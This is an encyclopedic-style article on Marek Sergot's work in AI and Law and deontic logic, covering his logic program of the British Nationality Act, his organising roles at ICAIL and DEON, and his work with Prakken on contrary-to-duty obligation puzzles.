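# Marek Sergot's influence on AI and Law and on normative multi-agent systems research

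## Who is Marek Sergot, and how did he help build these research communities?

Marek Sergot is an emeritus professor of computing at Imperial College London. He works on representing laws and regulations in computer programs, and on the logic of norms, institutions and action. He studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, and worked in mathematical modelling in the engineering industry. According to Stanford Law School's biography, *Marek Sergot*, he joined the Logic Programming Group at Imperial in 1979 and became a lecturer there in 1985. Imperial's *Emeritus and honorary staff* lists his interests as logics of action and agency; temporal, normative and legal reasoning; and formal theories of organisations.

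Researchers in AI and Law and in normative multi-agent systems have drawn on Sergot's work. The first field builds computer models of legal reasoning and software for legal tasks. The second designs groups of interacting programs that have rules to follow but can break them. In *The scientific contribution of Marek Sergot*, Kakas, Kowalski and other colleagues of Sergot credit him with methods that connect these fields to philosophical logic, legal theory and even bioinformatics. He also helped get the fields started by reading submissions, chairing programmes and editing proceedings, though how much he did varies considerably between venues.

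### Logic programs, norms and agents

A logic program is a set of facts and rules of the form "conclusion if conditions", from which a computer derives answers. Suppose one rule makes a person a British citizen if the person's father is a British citizen, and the facts are that John is Peter's father and that John is a British citizen. The computer then derives that Peter is a British citizen. The example comes from Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, in *A History of AI and Law in 50 papers*, who use it to discuss the program that Sergot and five co-authors published in 1986 to represent the British Nationality Act. (The real statute has more conditions.)

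Most such programs also use negation as failure, which means they treat a statement as false when they cannot prove it true. If a rule makes Peter a citizen unless he has renounced his citizenship, and nothing in the program shows that he has, the program infers that he is still a citizen. It would wrongly infer the same thing if he had renounced his citizenship but nobody had entered the renunciation.

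Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its standard form, O*A* means that *A* is obligatory, and *A* is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory. Under one axiom, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so no two obligations can contradict each other. Brown and Carmo (1996), in *Third international workshop on deontic logic in computer science*, give an example that has been a problem for deontic logic for decades. There must be no dog. If there is no dog, there must be no warning sign. If there is a dog, there must be a warning sign. There is a dog.

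Nobody finds these four sentences contradictory in English. Write *d* for "there is a dog" and *s* for "there is a sign", and a natural translation is:

- O(not *d*)
- O(if not *d*, then not *s*)
- if *d*, then O*s*
- *d*

The first two lines give O(not *s*) and the last two give O*s*, and the axiom forbids having both. Rewriting the second line as "if not *d*, then O(not *s*)" avoids the contradiction. But such a conditional counts as true whenever its first half is false, so the new line follows from the fact that there is a dog and adds no information, unlike the English rule it is supposed to represent. The problem comes from the third sentence, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that comes into force when someone violates another obligation. Law has many of these, such as damages, penalties and duties to repair.

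A normative multi-agent system is a system of interacting agents whose behaviour is governed by norms that they can violate. In an electronic marketplace where programs buy and sell, for example, a buyer may be able to take goods without paying, and the rules then determine what happens next, perhaps a fine or exclusion from the market. If the designer made it impossible to default, there would be little need for a norm. Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen, introducing AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), defined the research area as the intersection of two older ones, normative systems and multi-agent systems. The older idea of a normative system was already close to that of a normative multi-agent system. Brown and Carmo had described a normative system in 1996 as any set of interacting agents, human or computer, whose norms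 prescribe how they should behave and also provide for the possibility that they will not.

### ICAIL and its association

The International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL) first met in May 1987 at Northeastern University in Boston. Carole Hafner, a computer scientist there, was conference chair, and L. Thorne McCarty of Rutgers University was programme chair. The programme committee, which decides what papers a conference accepts, had five members: Donald Berman, Michael Dyer, Anne Gardner, Edwina Rissland and Sergot. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that Sergot was the only European. Each member of such a small committee must have had a real say in what work counted as part of the new field. That question was still open, and a panel at the meeting presented rule-based and case-based models of legal reasoning as competitors. Sergot came from the rule-based side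 and co-wrote a paper at the conference on turning welfare legislation into a logic program.

Rissland chaired the programme at the second meeting, in Vancouver in 1989. Sergot chaired it at the third, held at St Catherine's College, Oxford, in June 1991, which was the first ICAIL in Europe. The conference chair was Richard Susskind, then at the London solicitors Masons. Ide (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, circulated the call for papers. Authors had to post five copies of each paper to Sergot at Imperial by 15 January 1991, and he had two months to return decisions. Ten people reviewed with him, five North Americans and five Europeans, a much more even split than four years earlier. The Europeans each worked in a different country.

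The Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay of Clashfern, opened the Oxford meeting, and the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick gave an invited talk. Henning Herrestad of Norway criticised a formalisation that Sergot, the chair, had proposed for a contrary-to-duty puzzle like the one about the dog. Herrestad argued that it kept the sentences consistent but lost their independence. Another paper's authors founded SoftLaw after the conference. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe it as the most successful company to come out of legal expert systems, and Oracle later came to own it. Sergot deserves credit for running the process that selected these papers, but little for their content.

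The organisers had announced that they would found an international society at the Oxford meeting, and the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL) held its inaugural meeting there. However, the association's website now dates its founding to 1987, the year of the first conference. IAAIL's *Past Executive Committees* starts with 1992–93, when McCarty was president and Sergot vice-president. Sergot was president in 1994–95, with Rissland as vice-president, and she succeeded him. It does not list him on any later committee.

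Sergot was one of perhaps half a dozen people who got ICAIL going, but Hafner has a better claim to having done the most. Besides chairing the first conference, she was IAAIL's secretary-treasurer continuously from 1992 to 2003 and again in 2006–07, and she chaired the programme of the 2009 conference. She and Berman were leading figures behind the series from the start. McCarty and Gardner each chaired twice, and Sergot once. The work later spread widely, and IAAIL's *Past ICAILs* lists twenty different programme chairs for the twenty conferences up to 2025. IAAIL has also expanded the series, making it annual from 2025 and choosing Singapore for 2026, the first ICAIL in Asia.

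### The journal

By 1990 the field had conferences but no obvious place for long articles. Researchers sent them to law reviews or general computing journals, as Sergot and his co-authors had done with their article on the British Nationality Act. Berman and Hafner founded the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* for such articles, and its first four issues came out in 1992. Sergot was never one of its editors. Berman and Hafner edited it together, Giovanni Sartor joined them in 1995, and Kevin Ashley, Anja Oskamp, Trevor Bench-Capon and Matthias Grabmair followed over the next three decades.

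Sergot contributed a paper to the journal's first issue, written with Andrew Jones, on the place of deontic logic in representing law. The same issue had an article by David Skalak and Rissland on reasoning with legal cases and one by Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen on representing legal knowledge. The journal's own later assessment was that all three topics have been central to the field ever since, but this assessment comes from insiders and is harder to accept for deontic logic than for the other two. In its second decade the journal leaned towards ontologies (formal catalogues of the concepts in a domain), arguments and cases, and in its third towards machine learning. Still, the paper put deontic logic on the agenda of AI and Law just as the field acquired a journal of record.

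Jones, a philosopher then at the University of Oslo, had reviewed for Sergot's programme at Oxford and sat on IAAIL's first executive committee. The organisers of ICAIL in Maryland in May 1995 invited him and Sergot to teach a tutorial on deontic logic (Schobbens, 1996, in *Activities*). Sergot was president of IAAIL that year.

### DEON

John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa started the other conference series, DEON, in Amsterdam in December 1991, as a workshop on deontic logic in computer science. Sergot was not a founder of this series either. DEON's *First International Workshop* does not list him on the programme committee or among the three invited speakers, one of whom, Tom Maibaum, was a colleague from Imperial.

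Sergot's involvement began with the second workshop, in Oslo in January 1994, where he had a large role. Jones chaired the organising committee, which included Herrestad, the critic from Oxford. Jones and Sergot chaired the programme together. They also edited the proceedings, which contain fourteen papers according to DEON's list, and then a special issue of the philosophical journal *Studia Logica*, published in 1996. The special issue has revised versions of nine of the fourteen papers and an article by the Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. Both volumes include a paper on contrary-to-duty obligations by Henry Prakken and Sergot. The special issue probably did more for the subject than the proceedings, because it brought work that had started in computer science to logicians and philosophers who would never have seen the workshop volume.

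The 1994 programme committee shows how much the two communities overlapped. It included both McCarty and Sartor, and Sartor would later edit the law journal and preside over IAAIL. According to Brown and Carmo, a central issue of the Oslo meeting was how to represent conditional obligations and how they relate to default reasoning, in which one draws a conclusion but withdraws it if an exception turns up. Anyone who had tried to write a statute as a logic program would have recognised the problem, because statutes contain general rules with scattered exceptions.

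Two years later, at Sesimbra in Portugal, Sergot was one of four invited speakers, alongside Jones and the logicians Nuel Belnap and Krister Segerberg. Part of his talk was about automatic procedures for working out the normative positions agents can be in. A normative position is one complete, consistent combination of obligations and permissions regarding an act or state of affairs. DEON's call for papers lists him on the programme committee again for the 1998 workshop.

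In 2002 the workshop came to Imperial College. The call for papers, in the Logic List Mailing Archive's *2 conferences*, lists John Horty of the University of Maryland and Jones, by then at King's College London, as programme chairs, and Sergot as an ordinary member of the committee. He may well have helped with local arrangements, since the workshop's web page was on his department's server, but the call gives him no title for this. The call also gives a date in January, but the workshop took place in May, according to PhilEvents' list of past meetings.

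His connection with DEON lasted much longer than his time in office at IAAIL. DEON 2018's *Committees* lists him on the eleven-member steering committee for the whole series, and DEON 2018's *Programme* (2018) lists him as a keynote speaker, on defeasible conditional imperatives. When younger members of the community started an online seminar in October 2021, thirty years after the first workshop, they asked him to open it. His talk was called "What is deontic logic for?", and in the abstract, which Dong (2021) circulated in *DEON Seminar Series*, he wrote that he had considered another title, "Some things I have said about deontic logic that no-one paid attention to". This is a joke, but an odd one for a founding figure, and it is a reason not to read a long list of invitations as proof that people took up his ideas. The series continues, and PhilEvents' *18th International Conference on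 Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* announces the eighteenth conference for Hangzhou in the summer of 2027, which will be the first in Asia.

### The normative multi-agent meetings

Sergot had almost no organising role in normative multi-agent systems research, but he was early to the subject. In January 1995, at a meeting of the European research group ModelAge in Sophia Antipolis, he and Jones gave tutorial talks on formal theories of norm-governed and institutionalised interaction between agents. The same tutorial included a presentation from Rome, prepared by Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, on how an agent's mind might handle norms. The field first held a meeting under its own name ten years later.

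Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen founded and chaired the community's first meeting, in April 2005 at the University of Hertfordshire. Castelfranchi was on the programme committee. Sergot was not, but he co-wrote a paper with Lloyd Kamara and Jeremy Pitt on norm-governed networks that organise themselves, one of the thirteen that followed the chairs' introduction. From 2007 the community met every few years at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for week-long computing seminars. Sergot is not on the 2007 participant list in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-agent Systems*, or on the lists on the centre's pages for the 2009, 2012 and 2018 seminars. He may have been invited, as the organisers asked more than 80 people to the 2009 seminar and 44 came.

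The organisers of the 2007 seminar described a gap between their community and DEON's. They said DEON researchers kept to one formal language, deontic logic, while multi-agent researchers also used game theory and software engineering notations. The description fits Sergot badly, since he had been writing logic programs for longer than he had been going to deontic logic workshops. Two years later the participants noticed that argumentation theory was entering the field and deontic logic was losing importance. Some people were active in both communities, among them van der Torre, who co-founded the 2005 symposium and was chairing DEON's steering committee by 2018. Sergot sat on that committee with him, but people at the normative multi-agent meetings knew him mainly as an author.

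## How did his programs of legislation shape AI and Law?

In AI and Law, too, people know Sergot mainly as an author, above all of *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). The article describes how the group turned most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into about 500 rules that a computer could apply to individual people. The Act was controversial because it created several new classes of citizenship. It suited the experiment because it consisted largely of definitions, depended little on other statutes, and had no case law yet in the summer of 1983. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages that July and August without a lawyer's help. The group's microcomputer had 128 kilobytes of memory and could hold only about 150 of the rules, enough to cover how people acquire citizenship.

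### Citizenship by birth

Section 1(1) deals with people born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a citizen or had settled in the country. In the program this becomes, roughly:

- *x* acquires British citizenship on date *y* under section 1(1) if
- *x* was born in the United Kingdom, and
- the date of birth was *y*, and
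- *y* is no earlier than 1 January 1983, and
- on *y*, a parent of *x* was a British citizen or had settled in the United Kingdom.

Other rules define "parent" and "settled". Under a further rule, someone who has acquired citizenship is still a citizen on a later date if he is alive and the program cannot show that he has lost it in the meantime.

The article tests the program on whether Peter, an invented baby, is a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program starts from that conclusion and works backwards through the conditions, asking the user whenever its rules and stored facts do not settle one. The user answers that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, that he is alive and that his father is William. The program must then establish whether William was a citizen on the day Peter was born. William was born in 1952, so section 1(1) does not apply to him. But on 31 December 1982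 he was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right to live in Britain, and section 11 made such people British citizens the next day. Finally, the user confirms that Peter has not lost his citizenship, and the program concludes that he is a citizen under section 1(1). The user can type "how" to see the chain of rules behind the answer, or "why" in reply to a question to see the rule that needs the fact.

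Sergot had developed the question-asking part, query-the-user, as a general extension of logic programming. Without it, someone asking about Peter would have had to enter every relevant fact in advance, including facts about William's status in 1982 that few people would have known were relevant. Sergot and Peter Hammond built query-the-user into APES, an expert-system shell, which is a reusable program to which a developer adds the rules of a particular subject. According to Kakas and colleagues, the two men's small company, Logic Based Systems, marketed APES, whose other applications included the pension rules of India's central government.

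The rules took several attempts. At first the conclusion was simply that *x* is a British citizen. The authors had to add a section number and a date to their conclusions when they reached section 1(3), which gives a right to register to some people who are not citizens under the first two subsections. Section 47 then forced them to add a date to every rule with the word "parent" in its conditions. Under the Act a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate when its parents married, so a man could legally become a father years after the birth. The authors saw no alternative to this trial and error, at least for existing statutes.

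### The abandoned infant

Negation as failure works well for most of the Act's exceptions, such as the list in section 11(2) of people who do not become citizens under section 11(1). It is safe where the Act sets out every way something can be true.

Section 1(2), which covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom, was harder. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats such a baby as born in the country, after the Act came into force, to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. The condition about the parents therefore contains two negatives: it requires that nobody has shown that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent.

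Suppose someone finds a baby in London and nobody knows who the parents are. If both negatives are ordinary denials, they cancel out, and the baby is a citizen only if somebody proves that a parent qualified. If both are negation as failure, the program reasons as follows:

1. It tries to show that the baby has a qualifying parent, and fails because it has no information about the parents.
2. It therefore concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
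3. It takes this as showing the contrary, and does not grant citizenship.

The Act is meant to produce the opposite result. The first negative should mean that nobody has shown something to be true, and the second that it is false. Prolog, the logic programming language the group used, provided only the first kind of negative.

Sergot and his co-authors wrote a special rule for the second negative. The program can conclude that a baby was not born to a qualifying parent only if both parents are identified and it has established that neither qualified. Neither parent of the London baby is identified, so the program treats the baby as a citizen. But the user now has to supply negative facts, such as that the father was not a citizen, even though these in principle follow from the rest of the Act. Sergot and his co-authors admitted that this was not entirely satisfactory. Logic programming later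 acquired both kinds of negation, and Kakas and colleagues credit the article with anticipating this.

The exercise also revealed an apparent gap in the law. If the parents turn up later and neither qualified, the program has to withdraw its conclusion, and the child loses a citizenship everyone had taken for granted. The Act has no provision for this, and Sergot and his colleagues thought the drafters had not foreseen it. Sergot's group hoped such programs would help people test legislation before it came into force, and this possibility also came up when they demonstrated the program to Home Office officials in January 1984.

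### A method others could copy

Sergot and his colleagues represented the statute itself, section by section, in rules that stay close to its wording and structure, and left the inference to a general theorem prover such as Prolog. If Parliament amends a section, a programmer can find the corresponding rules and change them. Most builders of expert systems at the time began by interviewing experts, and found it slow and difficult to turn their knowledge into rules. Sergot and his colleagues pointed out that this problem almost disappears with legislation, because the law is already in writing.

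Sergot had arrived at this approach through LEGOL, Ronald Stamper's language for legal rules. LEGOL programs combined rules with instructions about the order in which to carry them out. In 1980 Sergot showed how to reinterpret both as statements of logic, so that one text could describe the law and simulate its effects. L. Thorne McCarty's TAXMAN had already put American corporate tax rules into a computer in the 1970s, and Layman Allen had argued in 1957 that symbolic logic could help people draft legal documents.

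The Imperial group went on to write programs for parts of the Immigration Act 1971, the regulations for government grants to industry and a large company's pension rules. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, described Imperial's projects as the first and best known of their kind, and noted that most later ones were European. One of these was Esplex, from her own city, Florence.

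### Supplementary benefit

In April 1986 Sergot and three others began work on a much less tidy body of law, the rules for supplementary benefit, which was paid to people whose needs no other benefit covered. Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues reported the results at ICAIL in 1987 in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*. The Act and its regulations filled about 600 pages. The team used only the roughly 120 pages that determine who is entitled to benefit, and estimated that they had covered 90% of the relevant law. Two people with no previous experience wrote the first version, some 450 clauses, in around two months. The later history of the field by Bench-Capon and colleagues combines these figures in a way that makes the program seem to cover 90% of the 600 pages.

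Nobody evaluated the program, and no legal expert helped write it. The team called the statistics "largely meaningless" because they had skipped some difficult problems and might have missed others. The study is more useful for the problems it uncovered.

Some exceptions had no limits. One section excluded medical and dental needs from a claimant's requirements, but allowed regulations to put them back or to exclude other things. The team found it best to ignore the section and work from the regulations, but they could only find out whether such regulations existed by looking through the whole volume.

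Cross-references could make a definition circular. Under regulation 9, a person was in full-time work if he worked at least 35 hours a week, unless an exemption applied. One exemption was for a self-employed person "working within the meaning of" that same definition. A self-employed plumber who works 40 hours is therefore in full-time work only if the exemption does not cover him, and it covers him only if he is in full-time work. A literal translation sends the program into an endless loop. The team could rewrite the rules to remove the loop, but then the exemption covered nobody. They decided that the phrase must refer here to the 35 hours alone, although elsewhere it seemed to refer to the whole definition, so the program needed two terms for one phrase in the law.

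Time was also more complicated than in the Nationality Act. Two stays in hospital with a gap of no more than 28 days between them counted as one continuous stay, whose length was the sum of the two. Decisions could also be retrospective. An official might decide that John was not entitled to benefit in March, but if John won an appeal in June, he would then count as having been entitled in March. A program needs to record both what was true in March and what people believed about March at different times. The team used special-purpose versions of the event calculus, the logic of events that Sergot had devised with Robert Kowalski, but found that provisions like these were difficult even for the full version.

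The legislation also contained open-textured conditions. For example, a claimant did not have to be available for work if he was "regularly and substantially engaged in caring for a severely disabled person". The team kept this as a single condition for the user to judge, because the best way to break it down depended on who the user was. The benefit office's manual equated severe disability with entitlement to certain other payments, so a clerk could look it up in the person's records, but an adviser outside the office often could not. Keeping the condition whole fitted the team's plan to write one neutral version of the law and add different material for clerks and for advisers. They acknowledged that the additions might be so extensive that writing two programs would have been easier.

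### Leith's attack and the rival approach

By then Leith (1986) had attacked the work in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, accusing the Imperial team of a muddled view of both the legal process and the usefulness of logic programming to it. The article grew out of his doctoral thesis in computer science, in which he had dismissed logic programming in a page or two until his examiners required him to deal with it properly.

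Leith (2010) restated the case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, denying that law has a settled core of meaning that a programmer can write down. He argued that lawyers push for whichever reading helps their client, and that a statute's meaning depends on who is arguing, about what and before which judge. Barristers he and John Morison interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of legal rules, and one thought almost every case depended on the judge. Leith imagined two opposing litigants in front of a judge, each waving a printout from an expert system that supported their side. He thought the Imperial approach had flourished because law schools taught a simple, rule-based picture of law and because the government's Alvey programme was spending heavily on computing research.

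Kowalski replied in *The Guardian* in April 1987. Sergot returned to the dispute in a portrait of Kowalski published in 2002 and, by Leith's account, suggested that Leith was wrong on most or all counts. The 1986 article already contained part of an answer. It stressed that the aim was only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. Much of the administration of law works this way. Clerks with no legal training decided supplementary benefit claims every day with the help of a manual, whereas Leith's evidence comes from barristers, who deal with disputes.

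Leith's criticism works better against the group's earlier, bolder statements. In 1982 Sergot had written that the law, once expressed in logic, could serve as "a program which interprets the law", but a program that asks its user whether someone is of good character leaves a good deal of interpretation to the user. Leith did, however, misread the group's use of counterfactuals. He wrote that they used them to represent legal causation and treated them as simple "if … then" statements. The 1986 article uses the word for provisions about people who would have become citizens had they not died, and lists these among the things its logic could not express properly.

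An outside assessment, COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. It argues that only courts and tribunals can settle what a vague term means, so a program that relies on its user's reading may produce a result the law would not support. Kowalski and Sergot had accepted something close to this in *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990). They thought a program with one fixed interpretation could help with routine administration, but that advising citizens or testing proposed legislation required programs with several, possibly conflicting, interpretations. This concedes a fair amount to Leith, but not that the whole enterprise was a mistake.

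The main rival approach within AI and Law started from decided cases. At the first ICAIL, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented HYPO, a program that finds earlier disputes that share important features with a new one and uses them to construct arguments for both sides. HYPO is suited to questions on which the nationality program had to consult the user. Sergot's group knew about this gap. The 1986 article mentions rules of thumb, drawn from past cases, as a way of making vague terms concrete, and Sergot and Bench-Capon had already written a paper on representing open texture with rules.

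Rissland and David Skalak, who worked on case-based reasoning, presented work on interpreting statutory terms in 1989 and on argument in areas of law guided by rules in 1991. According to Bench-Capon and colleagues, researchers now regard rules and cases as complementary, partly because ICAIL never put them in separate sessions. Rules can represent the structure of a statute, and cases can help to decide whether an undefined term applies. But combining them does not answer Leith's broader objection that a party with enough money at stake may contest any word, including one that the programmer thought was clear.

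### From SoftLaw to Logical English

Leith concluded in 2010 that legal expert systems had never succeeded. The best counterexample is SoftLaw. Governments in many countries use its software, now called Oracle Policy Management. In the history by Bench-Capon and colleagues, Adam Wyner writes that SoftLaw adopted key ideas from the Imperial work. It also chose its problems carefully, kept links between the rules and the original legislation, and had its users write in a controlled language, a restricted form of ordinary language that a computer can process. Kakas and colleagues likewise credit Sergot's work with inspiring some successful systems, and cite an article on Australian public administration. Because these judgements come from researchers in the field, some of them Sergot's collaborators, and not from SoftLaw's founders, they are better evidence that SoftLaw resembled the Imperial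 work than that it drew on it. Wyner adds that academics did not follow up with similar open-source tools. In the 1990s their interest in large-scale formalisation shifted to ontologies.

Interest has since revived under the name "rules as code", the practice of producing legislation in a form that computers can execute as well as in text for people to read. Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo (2021), in *Logical English for Legal Applications*, name this as one use for Logical English, a controlled language that a computer translates into Prolog. Their first example is section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act. The writer first declares sentence patterns with gaps to fill, such as one for saying that one person is the mother of another. In the rules, "a person" introduces someone new and "the person" refers back to them; the language does not allow pronouns. A lawyer can therefore read the rules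 without learning to program, though Kowalski and colleagues admit that writing them well is still difficult.

Translation can still expose mistakes in drafting. One of their examples is a loan agreement that gives a borrower two days to make up a missed payment after the lender gives notice of it. If the borrower does not, the whole debt falls due when the default occurs. Read literally, the agreement dates the default to the missed payment, so the borrower would have had to repay everything before anyone knew whether the payment would be made up in time. Their translation moves the default to the end of the two days.

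In April 2021 CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, gave its first CodeX Prize to Kowalski, Sadri and Sergot for their work on the Act. CodeX (2021) called the article one of the first and best-known works in computational law. Michael Genesereth, the centre's research director, also saw the article's impact in rule-based systems for medical diagnosis and fraud protection. The medical claim is doubtful, because MYCIN, a rule-based program that advised on antibiotics, dates from the 1970s.

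The influence on later legal languages is easier to see, but it is also limited. Kowalski and colleagues describe Oracle's rule language and Blawx, a newer tool for encoding law, as rooted in logic programming. RegelSpraak, which the Dutch tax administration has used for about a decade, came from a different tradition that deliberately avoided "if … then" rules, but over the years its designers moved to rules of the form "result if conditions". The nature of legislation may lead people to that form even if they have not read the 1986 article.

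## How did his logic of norms and institutions shape deontic logic and multi-agent research?

Sergot's early programs represented legislation without any deontic logic. Some members of the logic programming group at Imperial thought this was right because, in their view, statutes consist mostly of definitions. Section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act provides that a person "shall be a British citizen" if certain conditions hold, but this "shall" imposes no duty. Trevor Bench-Capon, who had worked with Sergot on the supplementary benefit program, argued in 1989 that words like "must", "shall" and "ought" in legal texts often need no special logical operator.

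### Does the law need a logic of obligation?

Henning Herrestad attacked this view at ICAIL in Oxford in 1991, and he used one of Sergot's own formalisations to do it. It concerned a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm had published in 1963:

- A certain man ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
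- He does not go.

The four sentences are consistent and none follows from the others, so a good formalisation should have both properties. Bench-Capon and colleagues recount that Herrestad found that Sergot's formalisation was consistent but that at least one of its sentences followed from the others. As a result, a program using it would return an unlimited number of wrong answers to questions about situations that had not occurred. For example, if the man does go, "if he does not go, he ought to sing" counts as true because its first half is false, and so does the same sentence with any other duty. Herrestad favoured a deontic logic by Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn, which has separate operators for ideal and less than ideal situations.

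Sergot ended up largely on Herrestad's side. In their article for the first issue of *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (1992), he and Jones cited Herrestad's work as evidence that some situations need deontic logic, while accepting that programmers can often manage without it. In *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2022), Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues quote the two questions that Jones and Sergot thought should decide the matter: whether anyone can violate the provision in any meaningful sense and, if so, whether the violation leads to a new state of affairs that the program has to represent.

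Nobody can violate section 1(1), so the nationality program could do without deontic logic there. Jones and Sergot's main example was the Imperial College library regulations. Suppose borrowers must return books by the due date, and the library lends nothing more to anyone with an overdue book. The second rule applies only to people who have broken the first. If a programmer wrote the first rule as a description of what borrowers do, no book would ever be overdue and the second rule would never apply. Jones and Sergot described this as a distinction between the ideal and the actual, and thought a program needed deontic logic whenever it had to reason about both.

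The wording of a provision does not reliably show whether it needs deontic logic. Governatori and colleagues point out that the Italian criminal code mostly expresses its prohibitions in the form "whoever does … is punished with …", without "must" or "ought".

Guido Governatori, who wrote this part of the survey, thinks the argument still holds and complains that recent "rules as code" projects ignore it. He also concedes that the failures he and Herrestad found in other logics do not prove that those logics can never work. Someone who already knows the right legal outcome can find a formula that produces it, but this rather defeats the purpose of having a program work it out. Jones and Sergot had much more effect on theories of legal reasoning than on legal software. By Governatori's count, the journal had published 19 articles since 1992 on techniques that use deontic logic, and only four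 of them discussed actual applications.

In a 1993 book chapter, the two men took the same approach to computer systems in general. Kakas and colleagues write that, in Sergot's view, computers can help people apply the law, and computer scientists can in turn learn from the way law governs a society.

### The fence around the cottage

Any deontic logic that allows for violation must handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Henry Prakken and Sergot worked on these in a 1994 workshop paper, an extended version in 1996 and a sequel in 1997. Their puzzle about the dog and the warning sign is a version of Chisholm's puzzle that doesn't involve time. The sequel, *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, returns to an even simpler example, from the regulations for a holiday cottage: there must be no fence, and if there is a fence, it must be a white fence.

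Suppose the owner puts up a fence. Write *f* for "there is a fence" and *w* for "there is a white fence". Standard deontic logic then produces a contradiction in four steps:

1. The first regulation is O(not *f*).
2. The second is "if *f*, then O*w*". Since *f* is true, O*w* follows.
3. A white fence is a fence, and in this logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. So O*f*.
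4. O*f* and O(not *f*) cannot both hold.

Rewriting the second regulation as O(if *f*, then *w*) does not help, because the first regulation already implies this formula. It equally implies that if there is a fence, it must be black.

Several remedies for Chisholm's puzzle fail here. One is to give the two obligations different times, but the fence stands there and is white at the same time. Another is to treat the condition as a state of affairs and the duty as an act, but here both are states of affairs. A third is to drop the rule behind step 3, but Prakken and Sergot objected that a ban on killing must surely imply a ban on killing by strangling.

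Even where there is no contradiction, the standard logic can give a strange result. *Contrary-to-duty Obligations* (Repplinger, 2010), a set of lecture slides on the 1996 article, goes through one of the article's examples. In it, you ought to keep your promise, you ought to apologise if you do not, and you have not kept it. It follows that you ought to keep the promise and also apologise for not keeping it. Prakken and Sergot called this a "pragmatic oddity", a term still in use.

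Some researchers, including L. Thorne McCarty, had proposed handling such cases with logics for rules that have exceptions, so that the duty to have a white fence would block the duty to have none. Prakken and Sergot answered by adding a regulation that permits a fence if the cottage is by the sea. A seaside owner with a fence has done nothing wrong. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed the regulation that any fence be white but is still in breach of the ban on fences, and must pay any fine for having one. If the duty to have a white fence cancelled the ban, there would be no grounds for that fine.

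Their own solution attaches a context to each obligation. The owner ought to have no fence, but *given that there is a fence*, he ought to have a white one. The second obligation is addressed to someone who takes the fence as settled, which the authorities need not do. The fact that there is a fence is no longer enough to derive an unconditional O*w*, so the derivation of the contradiction stops at step 2. A contrary-to-duty obligation becomes unconditional only when nobody can undo the violation. For example, someone who broke a promise yesterday can no longer keep it, so he ought unconditionally to apologise.

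In 1996 Prakken and Sergot also addressed which other obligations still apply within a context. Suppose the rules forbid killing and forbid offering people cigarettes, but require anyone who kills to offer the victim a cigarette first. On one natural reading these rules conflict, because the ban on offering cigarettes applies to killers too. Prakken and Sergot let an obligation carry over into a context only if one can still comply with it there and breaching it does not automatically put one in that context.

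The ban on cigarettes meets both conditions. The ban on fences fails the first once there is a fence. The ban on white fences, which follows from the ban on fences, meets the first condition because an owner with a fence could comply by painting it black. It fails the second because anyone with a white fence necessarily has a fence. The ban on white fences therefore does not carry over, and does not clash with the duty to have a white fence.

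These conditions were faulty because, with several primary obligations, irrelevant ones could carry over. Prakken and Sergot admitted this at the end of the article, and in 1997 they tried again with logics by Bengt Hansson and David Lewis that rank possible worlds from better to worse. In these logics, something is obligatory given a fence if it is true in all the best worlds that have a fence. This approach is consistent but too lenient, because "there must be no dog", "if there is a dog, there must be a sign" and "there must be no sign" do not conflict under it, even if the authorities insist that there are no exceptions.

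Attempts to tighten the ranking led to another surprise. The rules "there must be no dog" and "if there is a dog, it must be a poodle" are consistent. But to Prakken and Sergot, they seem inconsistent once "there must be no poodle" is added, although this new rule already follows from the first. In ordinary logic, adding a statement that already follows makes no difference. Prakken and Sergot concluded that a logic of contrary-to-duty obligations must distinguish the obligations someone has stated from those that merely follow, a step they said they had avoided for as long as possible. They only sketched the resulting system.

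Other researchers adopted the examples as tests. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, write that contrary-to-duty examples are always the first benchmarks for a new deontic logic, and they use both the dog and the cottage. In their version, a cottage near a cliff ought to have a fence, which again tests whether a logic distinguishes exceptions from violations. They find that logics for exceptions often fail to represent violated obligations, much as Prakken and Sergot had warned. Van der Torre had known this work from early on, since Sergot sat on the committee for his doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Obligations* (1997).

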